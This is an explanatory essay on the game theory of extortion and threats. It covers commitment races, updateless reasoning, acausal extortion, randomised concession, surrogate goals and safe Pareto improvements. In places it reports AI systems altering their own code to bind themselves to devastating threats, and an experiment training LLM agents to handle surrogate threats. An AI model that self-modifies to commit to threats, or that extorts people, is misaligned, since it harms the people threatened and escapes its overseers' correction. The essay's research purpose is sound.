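| Nobody | The victim refuses and the extortionist walks away |
| The extortionist, before the victim does | The extortionist threatens and the victim pays |
| The victim, before the extortionist does | The extortionist makes no threat |
| Both, before either sees the other's commitment | The victim refuses and the machine tortures them |

Schelling lists several ways for a threatener to commit without a machine, such as staking its reputation, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. He treats each as a penalty that people impose on themselves for failing to act, and the penalty must be large enough to change their choice. The extortionist needs a penalty of more than $500 for not carrying out the threat, while the victim needs one of more than $999,000 for paying. If neither can stake more than $10,000,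 only the extortionist can commit this way. The victim would have to make payment impossible instead, for example by keeping the money behind a time lock.

The victim doesn't have to be sure of the commitment, either. Paying leads to a smaller expected loss whenever the chance that the extortionist will carry out its threat is above c/H, which is one in 1,000. If the threatened harm is terrible enough, the victim can therefore do better by paying even when the commitment is weak, unless the harm is so extreme that the victim stops believing the threat.

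### Reputation and the chain store

An extortionist could try to rely on reputation instead of a machine, but Selten (1974) found a difficulty with this in *The Chain Store Paradox*. A chain store faces a possible competitor in one town after another, and it could start a ruinous price war with the first to scare off the rest. An extortionist that meets 20 victims in turn is in a similar position if each hears what happened to the earlier ones. Torturing the first victim for refusing would cost it $500 and might frighten the other 19 into paying $1,000 each. But the twentieth victim can safely refuse, because the extortionist would have nobody left to frighten by torturing them. Since the twentieth will refuse in any case, torturing the nineteenth would achieve nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier victim, back to the first.

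Selten found the conflict between this argument and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality. Trockel (1986) calls the credibility of threats the crucial point in the debate, and mentions later work by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts, which showed that a little uncertainty about what kind of opponent one faces can make a reputation worth having.

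When the threat is torture, very little uncertainty is enough to make victims pay. Suppose every victim thinks there is a 1% chance that the extortionist has a machine. That is above the one-in-1,000 threshold for paying, so even the twentieth victim pays. If the nineteenth victim refused, an extortionist without a machine would torture them, because spending $500 to keep the twentieth victim uncertain earns it $1,000. The same holds for every earlier victim, so they all pay and the extortionist never has to torture anyone.

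The extortionist must also credibly promise not to torture a victim who pays, since nobody pays to avoid torture that will happen anyway. The torturer in the running case has no reason to torture someone who has paid. A sadist that gains $300 from torture does, which complicates the advice to pay sadists. In Shavell and Spier's model, a threatener who would benefit from carrying out the threat can't commit to stop once the victim has paid. If their dealings have a fixed end, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. If they have no fixed end, the victim can make a stream of payments, and the threatener holds off to keep receiving them. For example, if the sadist values a dollar next year at 90 cents now, payments of $34 a year starting next year are worth $306 to it, slightly more than the $300 it would gain from torture.

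### Racing to commit

If committing first is an advantage, both parties will want to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that care only about the consequences of their actions and not about how a situation arose. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

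An agent commits first, in the sense that matters here, if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, even if it does so later in time. An extortionist that works out the victim's policy before settling its own has in effect let the victim commit first. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor can therefore have the advantage, because the better predictor can see the worse one's commitments. In predictor extortion the worse predictor is usually the victim, but this helps only victims who would keep to their policy when threatened, and the extortionist can recognise those who wouldn't.

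An agent in a hurry may also commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He suggests this would have gone badly if she could have bound herself to carry out the threat. He worries mainly about AI systems, which might bind themselves by altering their own code. Two of them might each commit to punishing bullies, disagree about what counts as bullying, and end up at war years later.

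Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may commit while they are still ignorant, because each would benefit individually from committing sooner, even though they would all benefit from thinking for longer. He thinks people rarely carry out devastating threats because they find it hard to bind themselves and have to fear retaliation, whereas some AI systems may not. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

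### The symmetry objection

A victim can justify ignoring the extortionist's commitment by pointing out that extortionists will make such commitments if victims respond to them. The extortionist can justify ignoring the victim's policy of refusing in the same way, since victims will adopt such policies if extortionists respond to them. Each therefore has the same reason to stand firm and leave the other to adjust.

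DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses this symmetry to argue that firmness isn't enough. Committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones works if the other party then chooses its best response to that commitment. But someone who commits this way has refused to adapt to the other party for fear of exploitation, and shouldn't be confident that the other party will reason differently.

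The argument is symmetrical, but the payoffs in the running case aren't. Let u be the probability, in the victim's view, that the extortionist will threaten whatever the victim's policy is. Suppose that otherwise it forecasts perfectly and threatens only payers. By the earlier threshold for false alarms, refusing is better only if u is below one in 1,000. Let r be the probability, in the extortionist's view, that the victim will refuse whatever it does, and suppose that other victims pay once they see that it is committed. Committing to threaten everyone then brings in

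1,000(1 − r) − 500r = 1,000 − 1,500r,

which is a profit if r is below two-thirds. The victim has to be more than 99.9% sure that the extortionist will adapt, while the extortionist needs to be only a little more than one-third sure that the victim will.

Both conditions can hold at once. If the extortionist thinks that half of all victims refuse regardless, and the victim thinks that one extortionist in 10,000 threatens regardless, both will commit and the result will be torture, even though each made the better choice by its own estimates.

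### Why updateless reasoning does not settle the race

Updateless reasoning lets a victim follow the policy that looked best before the extortionist did anything. This doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the extortionist can be updateless too. DiGiovanni points out that two such agents are more or less back in a game of Chicken, choosing without knowledge of each other's moves. The more each agent expected the other to yield, the more reason it has to be aggressive.

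Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, describes the difficulty as a trade-off. A victim who gives in only if the extortionist has already committed will avoid torture, but gives the extortionist a reason to commit. Refusing regardless removes that reason, but the victim suffers if the extortionist has committed anyway. Soto argues that no rule settles which policy is better for every agent, because the answer depends on what each agent believed about the others beforehand. Agents that start with different beliefs may adopt policies that clash.

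Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because it can learn whatever it likes and then react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but the trade-off remains, because the past self still has to decide how the agent should react. A reader illustrated this with "HawkBot", a program that never swerves in Chicken. If you swerve when you meet HawkBot, others will turn themselves into HawkBots to exploit you. If you don't swerve, you are a HawkBot yourself, and two HawkBots crash when they meet.

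Another reader suggested a compromise in which agents accept whatever they work out by thinking but are updateless about what they observe. Thinking would then never be a disadvantage, so nobody would have a reason to commit hastily. Soto doubts that everyone would follow this rule, since agents that didn't might be able to exploit those that did.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed the opposite remedy, which is to commit before simulating the other party. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) An extortionist's commitment can't influence a victim who hasn't looked at it. But the extortionist can refuse to look as well, and two commitments made blindly may conflict. Within days, the essay's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. This left only the narrower claim that the proposal might stop a small overlap between the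 two sides' commitments from ending in disaster.

### What might break the tie

Defenders of refusal reply that extortionists who make threats regardless of whether the victim will pay do badly when most victims refuse. By the formula above, if 90% of victims refuse, such an extortionist loses $350 per threat on average. It should either stop making threats or learn to tell which victims will refuse, and once it can do that, refusers are safe.

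But refusers also do badly among such extortionists. Each time the two meet, the extortionist loses $500 and the refuser loses the equivalent of $1,000,000. If these losses determine who survives, the refusers could die out first. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) makes FDT compete directly with other theories and argues that it performs well, but the outcome depends on which games the agents play and whom they meet. DiGiovanni sees no clear pressure in favour of theories like FDT, because a CDT agent that expects to meet predictors can commit in advance to whatever policy does best.

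Refusers do better if they can retaliate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* shows that a counterthreat to punish the extortionist for carrying out its threat works like an increase in the cost of carrying it out. If the victim's friends would make the torturer lose $20,000 for carrying out its threat, that cost rises from $500 to $20,500. The torturer would then have to be more than 95% sure of payment before making the threat, up from 33%.

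The same essay suggests that an updateless extortionist might hold back because it could have been the victim. If it was equally likely to have had either role, and its choice is closely linked to the choices of others like it, a general practice of threatening and paying gains it nothing on average, since it would win $1,000 half the time and lose $1,000 the other half. Any refusal would be a pure loss. This reasoning won't deter an extortionist that takes into account that it is strong and its victims are weak.

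Shared expectations could also decide who gives in. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) describes two people who can each claim an asset worth 99 or leave it to the other. If both claim it, each loses 1. In one equilibrium the first person claims it and the second defers, and in another the roles are reversed. Myerson interprets ownership as a shared expectation about which one will happen. A general expectation that nobody pays extortionists would protect people's money in a similar way, even if everyone were selfish.

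That explains how the equilibrium without threats could last, but it doesn't show that rational agents must reach it. John Harsanyi and Selten tried to find a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game using only the payoffs. According to Myerson, Schelling's response was that any theorist's rule would sustain itself once everyone accepted it. That applies equally to the rule that rational victims refuse and the rule that they pay.

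Some people expect very intelligent agents to agree on the better rule anyway. DiGiovanni objects that agents may face high-stakes bargaining before they are that intelligent, and that two agents with the same decision theory can still model a problem differently. Soto adds that intelligence helps most with tasks of fixed difficulty. A better Go program will beat more humans, but its chances against a copy of itself won't improve.

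### When the parties can read each other

Perhaps the race would end if each party could see exactly how the other makes decisions. Game theorists study this with program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. DiGiovanni gives an example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Then both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching programs. Even CDT agents can cooperate this way, because each program's text causally affects what the other program does.

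A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect over a trivial difference in the code. Other programs cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will, or simulate their opponent and respond to what it does. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, so each occasionally cooperates without running the simulation.

These methods work when both players want the same change, from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In extortion they want different outcomes, and each of the following pairs of programs is an equilibrium:

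- The victim's program always refuses, and the extortionist's program threatens only if the victim's program would pay.
- The extortionist's program always threatens, and the victim's program pays only if the extortionist's program would threaten even a refuser.

The first pair leads to no threat and the second to a payment of $1,000. If the programs can transfer smaller sums, any payment between $0 and $1,000 can also be an equilibrium. In general, program equilibrium can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise finds no obvious solution for agents that can simulate each other perfectly.

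Program equilibrium in its basic form also assumes that nobody has private information. Models of conditional disclosure drop this assumption and let a program reveal a private fact, with proof, on condition that the other program will use it only in certain ways. Suppose an extortionist demands $1,000 from a victim who has only $600. The victim would like to prove they have no more, but fears that the extortionist would search their finances for something else to take. Their program could reveal the bank balance only to a program that would reduce its demand and ask for nothing more. Such disclosure can prevent torture that results from a misunderstanding, but it doesn't determine whether the victim has to pay at all.

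In a simulation game, a player can pay to simulate the other player before acting. Suppose simulating a victim costs the extortionist $50 and reveals the victim's policy with certainty, and a share q of victims would pay. Threatening everyone earns the extortionist an average of 1,500q − 500 dollars per victim, while simulating everyone and threatening only those who would pay earns 1,000q − 50.

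| Share of victims who would pay | What the extortionist does | What happens to refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Threatens everyone without looking | Torture |
| 5% to 90% | Simulates everyone and threatens the payers | Nothing |
| Under 5% | Threatens nobody | Nothing |

A predictable refuser is therefore safe only if there are enough other refusers to make prediction worth paying for. People have a reason to become payers in the top row and refusers in the middle row, where the extortionist's profits shrink as more people become refusers. The equilibrium a population reaches can depend on its initial share of refusers.

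### Threats that nobody sends

An extortionist usually has to tell the victim what it wants. Schelling observes that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't reach the victim's family. He suggests a law, perhaps impractical, that would immediately confine all interested friends and relatives whenever a kidnapping occurred.

Some people worry about threats that nobody sends, which they call acausal extortion. The victim reasons that some distant or future agent might exist, that it would want something from them, and that it would torture anyone who had worked this out and refused. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. It is named after the forum user who proposed it. The victim has to imagine this extortionist to be threatened by it.

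Commitment is the weakest point of such a threat. Torture takes resources, and the extortionist can benefit only if the prospect of torture influenced the victim. But the victim has never seen the real extortionist and responds only to their own picture of it. An extortionist that tortures refusers therefore gets no more from this victim than one that inspires the same picture but doesn't torture. It would have a reason to follow through only if the victim understood it well enough to tell the difference. Kokotajlo thinks that bluffing is impossible in acausal bargaining because the other parties can observe one's thoughts. That may be true of agents that can model each other in detail, but a person guessing about a superintelligent machine can't observe its thoughts.

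The victim also has to guess what the extortionist wants. One can imagine an AI that punishes people for not helping it, and just as easily a rival that punishes people for helping the first. Let a be the probability that refusing leads to torture and b the probability that paying does. Paying is worthwhile only if a − b is greater than c/H, which is one in 1,000 with the stakes used so far. If the harm is vast, a tiny excess of a over b is enough, and the two are unlikely to be exactly equal. But the victim has no good evidence about which is larger. If a guess were enough, a sufficiently terrible story could justify paying for anything.

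The lack of a letter also changes what the decision theories recommend. In Mechanical Blackmail, an EDT agent pays because the letter proves that the threat exists. Without that proof, if the extortionist targets only people it expects to pay, refusing is evidence that there is no threat. An FDT agent still refuses, for its usual reason. A CDT agent ignores an extortionist that its choice can't affect, such as one in another universe, and treats a future one like any other speculative danger. Schwarz's objection to refusing, that the victim already faces the threat, doesn't apply to someone who has only imagined it.

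Someone who has already thought of such an extortionist may fear that it is too late to ignore it, but they can still decide not to act on the thought. An extortionist that predicted this decision would have nothing to gain from threatening them. Schelling warns that being out of town when the messenger arrives is useless if the sender is already committed to the threat. But imagining an extortionist, unlike hearing from a messenger, provides no evidence of a commitment.

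## Can a victim sometimes pay, or deflect the threat, without inviting more threats?

A victim can make threats unprofitable without refusing all of them. In the running case, the extortionist breaks even when the chance of payment is one in three, so a victim who pays slightly less often than that gives it no reason to make a threat. If a threat comes anyway, through a false alarm or a blind commitment, this victim has some chance of escaping torture.

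### Accepting unfair offers most of the time

The idea comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A CDT agent accepts $1 because that is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this has no reason to offer more. In experiments, most people offer about $5 and reject offers much lower than that. Rejecting everything under $5 gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but the responder then gets nothing from someone who honestly thinks $4 is fair and offers that.

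Yudkowsky's solution is to accept low offers just rarely enough that the proposer can't gain by making them. He explains it in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, an essay about voters who punish a politician by supporting a worse one. If two players are splitting $10, an offer of $4 leaves the proposer with $6. The responder accepts that offer slightly less than 5/6 of the time, so the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 they would get from an even split.

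| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | $6 | Just under 83% | Just under $5 | About $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | Just under 71% | Just under $5 | About $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | Just under 56% | Just under $5 | About $0.56 |

The responder subtracts a little more from the probability of accepting as offers get worse, so the proposer always does best by offering $5. Yudkowsky says the aim is to limit losses when people honestly disagree about what is fair, not to punish greed. He admits that nobody has derived the rule from first principles.

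Others have extended the rule to commitments and threats. In a game of Chicken, suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, the one who swerves loses 1, and each loses 100 in a crash. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each can expect to gain 2. Now one of them commits to going straight. If the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver expects

5p − 100(1 − p),

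which is less than 2 if p is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. By swerving 97% of the time, the second driver leaves the first with an expected 1.85, so the first would have done better to toss the coin. The second driver now crashes 3% of the time, whereas someone who never gave in would crash every time.

### Paying one threat in three

In the running case, the threat is unprofitable if the victim pays with probability below k/(c + k), which is one-third. If the victim pays with probability 0.33, the extortionist's expected return is 0.33 × $1,000 − 0.67 × $500 = −$5.

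Suppose the extortionist threatens everyone who always pays (t = 1), and mistakenly threatens one in 2,000 of the people it would lose money by threatening (f = 0.0005). A victim who pays with a probability p below one-third then has an expected loss of f × (pc + (1 − p)H).

| Policy | Chance of a threat | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 100% | $1,000 |
| Never pay | 0.05% | $500 |
| Pay with probability 0.33 | 0.05% | About $335 |

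Paying sometimes therefore costs a third less than never paying. It can't save more here, because the victim still refuses two threats in three. If the torture were as bad as losing $1 billion, paying sometimes would cost about $335,000, and always paying would be far better. Paying sometimes raises the highest false alarm rate at which the victim should resist at all only slightly, from one in 1,000 to about one in 670.

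The probability of paying also has to fall as the demand rises. If the victim had a 33% chance of paying any demand, the extortionist could demand $2,000 and expect to gain $325. For a demand of c dollars, the limit on the probability is 500/(c + 500), which is 83% for $100, 20% for $2,000 and less than 5% for $10,000.

### The cost of doing harm sets the limit

If the extortionist loses nothing by torturing, k is zero and so is the safe probability. Any chance of payment would then make the threat worth trying, so only a policy of never paying removes the incentive. A victim who has no idea how much the extortionist would lose by torturing should also refuse every time, because the loss might be close to zero.

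In Mechanical Blackmail, carrying out the threat costs the extortionist $1,000,000, and the safe probability is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or just over 99.9%. If the victim pays 99.9% of the time, the extortionist expects to gain $999 from payments and lose $1,000 from refusals, so she does better not to start the program. With a false alarm rate of 0.09%, the victim's expected loss is $900 if she never pays, but only about $1.80 if she pays 99.9% of the time.

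This changes the earlier verdict on Mechanical Blackmail, which came from comparing only always paying with never paying. An FDT agent that can randomise should nearly always pay when the letter comes. That makes FDT look less reckless in Schwarz's example of the $1 demand. If exposure would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000 too, the victim needs to refuse only about one such demand in a million, though Schwarz could still call that one refusal insane.

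### What the victim has to know

The victim must know the extortionist's costs very precisely to choose a probability just below the limit. Suppose torture costs the extortionist $450 instead of $500. It then expects to gain $28.50 by threatening a victim who pays with probability 0.33, so it makes the threat every time. The victim's expected loss rises from $335 to about $670,000. The mixed policy is better than never paying only if the chance of such a misjudgement is below about one in 4,000. A victim who pays with probability 0.10 has a wider margin for error, because threats remain unprofitable as long as torture costs more than about $111. But this policy's expected cost is $450, only $50 less than that of never paying.

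The extortionist must also be able to tell victims apart. If it commits to threatening everyone, each victim who always refuses costs it $500, and the plan loses money once two-thirds of victims refuse. A victim who pays with probability 0.33 costs it only $5 on average. If the remaining victims always pay, the plan stays profitable until more than 99.5% of victims pay with that probability. Occasional payers therefore protect everyone else much less than refusers do. Yudkowsky sets aside the case where the responder belongs to a partly exploitable population and the other side is testing whether it can exploit them.

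Repeated demands cause a similar problem. A victim who pays with probability 0.33 each time has a 55% chance of paying by the second demand, well above the safe limit. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers $1, then $5 if the responder rejects it, can expect about $7.22. The victim therefore has to set one probability for the whole encounter, even though a second offer is sometimes an honest response to new information.

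The rule also requires an idea of what is fair, and Yudkowsky uses a standard formula called the Shapley value. Small disagreements about fairness cause small losses on average. If the responder thinks an even split of the $10 is fair and the proposer sincerely thinks it deserves $6, they lose the money about one time in six, but if the proposer thinks it deserves $9, they lose it 44% of the time. The responder could reduce these losses by revising its idea of fairness after each failure, but a stubborn proposer could then train it to accept less and less.

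In extortion, the two sides may disagree about whether there is a threat. Someone who thinks the victim owes them $1,000 may intend harm whether or not they expect the victim to pay. Refusing two out of three such demands then leads to harm without preventing any threats.

### If the extortionist can foresee the coin

All these calculations assume that the extortionist can predict the probability of payment but not what the victim will do each time. If it can also predict how the victim's coin will land, it threatens the victim only when the coin will land on "pay". With a perfect predictor, the victim then loses $1,000 on 33% of occasions, an average of $330, whereas a policy of never paying costs nothing.

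With the false alarm rate of 0.0005, the average cost is

0.33 × $1,000 + 0.67 × $500 = $665.

This is more than the $500 cost of never paying. If the extortionist can foresee how the coin will land, the victim is a payer on some days and a refuser on others, so the average cost always lies between the costs of those two policies.

The victim therefore needs a source of randomness that the extortionist can't predict, such as a physical device that produces a number only after the threat arrives. A choice that only feels arbitrary won't work if the extortionist can simulate the victim's mind. The victim also has to follow the device's result, because a good predictor would recognize someone who would roll again after getting "refuse" as a payer. Paying still saves $999,000 after the result is "refuse", so randomizing doesn't settle whether refusing can be rational at that point.

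### Giving the extortionist something else to threaten

Surrogate goals are a way to reduce the harm done when a threat is carried out. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests giving an agent an extra goal that is pointless in itself, so that extortionists will threaten that goal instead of what really matters. Caspar Oesterheld had proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

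In Baumann's example, Alice is afraid that someone will threaten to kill her. She makes herself care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. An extortionist can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and the extortionist carries out the threat, she gets a sphere she doesn't want, but she is alive. Such spheres hardly ever occur naturally, so the new goal doesn't affect the rest of her life.

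People can't easily change what they care about, and Baumann mainly has AI systems in mind. But a victim could give the goal to a representative who decides for them. Suppose the victim in the running case appoints a representative who is as determined to stop the extortionist from burning $490 of its own money as to stop it from torturing the victim. The representative gives in to nine out of ten threats of either kind.

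| | Threat of torture | Threat to burn $490 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's loss after a refusal | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Extortionist's loss after a refusal | $500 | $490 |
| Victim's expected loss per threat | $100,900 | $900 |
| Extortionist's expected gain per threat | $850 | $851 |

The extortionist prefers the threat to burn money because it is slightly easier to carry out. The victim still pays as often, so the surrogate goal does not help make extortion unprofitable. Baumann accepts this and notes that an agent can combine surrogate goals with other defences.

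Deflecting the threat can naturally be combined with a policy of refusing. If the representative always refused both kinds of threat, the extortionist would have no more reason to make threats than before. When it threatened the victim by mistake, it would burn some money and leave the victim unharmed. With a false alarm rate of 0.0005, this would reduce the cost of the refusing policy from $500 to nothing.

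### Will the extortionist threaten the new goal?

The extortionist has to believe that the representative really cares about the burnt money. Baumann points out that once Alice has her new goal, she has a reason to keep it secret, because news of it invites threats. She can therefore announce the change more convincingly before she makes it. If the extortionist thinks the goal is a trick, it will threaten her life as before. It might also threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere. Baumann suggests that Alice care more about larger spheres, so that an extortionist that wants a more serious threat can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead.

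The surrogate threat must also cost about as much to carry out as the real one. If the representative cared about the extortionist burning $100, a threat would be worth making whenever the chance of payment was above 9%, compared with 33% for torture. If the representative cared only about the extortionist burning $600, the extortionist would keep threatening torture.

It is difficult to choose a surrogate threat with the right cost if only the extortionist knows how much each threat would cost it, for example in damage to its reputation. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem. Suppose torture costs some extortionists $200 and others $800, and the victim can't tell which kind they face. A surrogate threat that costs $490 deflects only the second kind. One that costs $190 deflects both, but the second kind then needs only a 16% chance of payment to break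 even, compared with 44% when it threatens torture.

### The temptation to refuse

Once the representative has the surrogate goal, refusing a threat to burn money doesn't harm the victim, so the victim would like the representative to refuse every such threat. But if the representative resists those threats more firmly than threats of torture, the extortionist has a reason to go back to threatening torture. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore asks for "concession equivalence", meaning that the representative is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat of real harm that costs about the same to carry out.

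The order of decisions may matter too. Someone who knows that a surrogate goal is coming can be reckless when deciding how firmly to resist threats, because they won't suffer the consequences. A representative that already has the goal when it makes this decision still has something to lose.

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and argued that it fails because the changed agent would want to change again. Alice now dreads the sphere, so she has a reason to protect herself with another surrogate goal or to get rid of this one. Baumann replies that she could commit to keeping the goal. An updateless agent wouldn't need a new goal, since it could follow a policy of taking threats about spheres seriously. But it would then pay $1,000 to prevent something it knows is harmless. Anyone who agrees with Schwarz that a victim shouldn't refuse just because of a policy should also say that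 this agent shouldn't pay just because of one.

Oesterheld himself has pointed out that surrogate goals can be better than an agent's default strategy without being better than every other strategy. A victim who can make credible commitments might do better by committing to refuse.

### Trying it with language models

Software agents can at least learn to respond to surrogate threats as intended. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios in which someone makes a demand and threatens either to do harm, such as spending $100 on hostile advertising, or to burn the same amount of money. They wanted each model to give in to the threat to burn money as often as it had originally given in to the threat of harm.

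Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked badly. Further training worked much better, as did a three-step method. In that method, the model decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by 1% to 5%, while further training changed it by about 9%.

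The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Before the researchers adjusted the instructions, some models seemed never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The experiments tested only the victim's side, not whether an extortionist would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to threaten it.

### Safe Pareto improvements

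Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have played, so they don't have to agree on who would have given in.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative who can demand the desert with an army or hold back. If both demand it, there is a war and each country loses 3. If only one does, its country gains 2 and the other gets nothing. If both hold back, each country gains 1. The countries can agree to send representatives without armies and tell them to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should choose the same way. But if both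 demand the desert, there is no war, and each country gains 1 instead of losing 3.

This argument assumes that the representatives ignore any option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, since otherwise it could send an army against an unarmed rival.

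DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) propose a different method, called renegotiation, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each party submits a program that bargains as it would have anyway. If the bargaining fails, the programs look for an outcome that is better for both parties than the conflict, and accept it if their proposals match. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of this work, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain that each party is guaranteed an outcome at least as good as the agreement it likes least.

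In the running case, the victim's least preferred agreement is paying $1,000, and the extortionist's is getting nothing. To meet both guarantees after a refusal, the victim could destroy $1,000 of their own money and the extortionist could leave without carrying out the threat. That is far better for the victim than torture, and it saves the extortionist $500.

But this safety net gives both sides a reason to be more aggressive. Refusing now leaves the victim no worse off than paying, so they may as well refuse every time. The extortionist loses nothing if a threat fails, so any chance of payment makes a threat worth trying. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses a possible solution, in which each party takes part only if the other makes the same demands it would have made without the safety net. Checking this requires knowing what the other party would have done, which may be feasible for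 programs that can read each other but is much harder for people.

The parties may also disagree about which improvement to use. The victim would rather destroy $1 than $1,000, and the extortionist would rather receive the money than see it destroyed. DiGiovanni and his co-authors suggest that each party propose a set of acceptable outcomes, none of which gives the other side more than it would get by giving in completely. They show that each party then prefers to take part under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, including that a party doesn't expect others to punish it for offering the safety net.

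### Selling the cost of a conflict

Safe improvements can also work without representatives. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies "token games", in which the players write down their moves, having committed in advance to what they will do for each combination of written moves. In its version of Chicken, every outcome is worth a total of 6 to the two drivers except a crash, in which each loses 9. Before playing, they sell an outsider a contract that pays the outsider 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they avoid the crash, receive a total of 6 and pay out 24, so each ends up 9 worse off, just as if they had crashed. The contract doesn't change their reasons for daring or swerving, so they gain whatever the outsider paid for it.

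The running case would need such an outsider because, under Sauerberg and Oesterheld's conditions, payments between the victim and the extortionist can't produce a safe improvement. Their payoffs add up to zero, the highest total of any outcome, both when there is no threat and when the victim pays, so neither of those outcomes can become better for one party without becoming worse for the other. A token game must also preserve the relative sizes of each party's gains and losses, so if the payoffs from those two outcomes stay the same, the payoffs from torture must too.

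Under a contract with an outsider, a victim who refused would pay the outsider $1,000,000 instead of being tortured, and the extortionist would pay the outsider $500. Few victims have that much money. The arrangement would also reward the extortionist for being dangerous. If the extortionist was sure to make the threat and the victim had a 10% chance of refusing, the contract would be worth $100,050. If the victim and the extortionist split the price equally, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose, the extortionist would get about $50,000 before it had threatened anyone.

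## Do fair bargaining rules reward the power to hurt?

The best-known rules for fair bargaining do reward the power to hurt. If two people can pay each other, then under the standard solution in bargaining theory, the victim in the running case would pay the torturer $499,750, nearly 500 times what it demanded. Someone who refuses all threats still needs a bargaining rule to agree on the price of bread and to judge which offers are unfair.

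### The disagreement point

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill should each expect from a chance to cooperate. The answer depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Let d₁ and d₂ be those payoffs, and let u₁ and u₂ be the payoffs from a possible agreement. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than no agreement, the parties should choose the one with the largest value of

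(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Nash derived this rule from four assumptions about the agreement the parties reach. The agreement doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's satisfaction. No other possible agreement is better for both parties. If the situation is symmetrical, both gain equally. And removing options the parties didn't choose wouldn't change their choice.

To see why these assumptions lead to the product, we can choose units so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No possible agreement then has gains totaling more than 2, because some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a larger product. We can therefore add imaginary agreements until the list is symmetrical, without any total exceeding 2. The parties would choose gains of 1 each from this longer list, and removing the imaginary agreements doesn't change their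 choice.

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a larger one. The gains needn't be equal, because the two scales have no common unit.

Money provides a common unit. The parties then choose whatever brings in the largest total, S, and split the gain over the disagreement point equally. The first party gets

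d₁ + (S − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (S + d₁ − d₂)/2.

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai 2011) illustrates the effect of a better alternative with a manufacturer and a distributor. Say a product costs $20 to make and the distributor can sell it for $100. If neither can earn anything without the other, each makes $40. If the manufacturer could sell to someone else for $50, its disagreement payoff would be $30, and it would get $55 while the distributor got $25. Each extra dollar the manufacturer could make elsewhere shifts 50 cents of profit from the distributor to the manufacturer.

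The formula contains d₁ − d₂, so a party gains as much by lowering the other's disagreement payoff by a dollar as by raising its own by a dollar. A manufacturer with no other buyer could also get $55 if it could do $30 of damage to the distributor's van at no cost to itself. Nash's 1950 paper avoids such cases by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, an assumption that extortion violates.

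### Choosing what to do if talks fail

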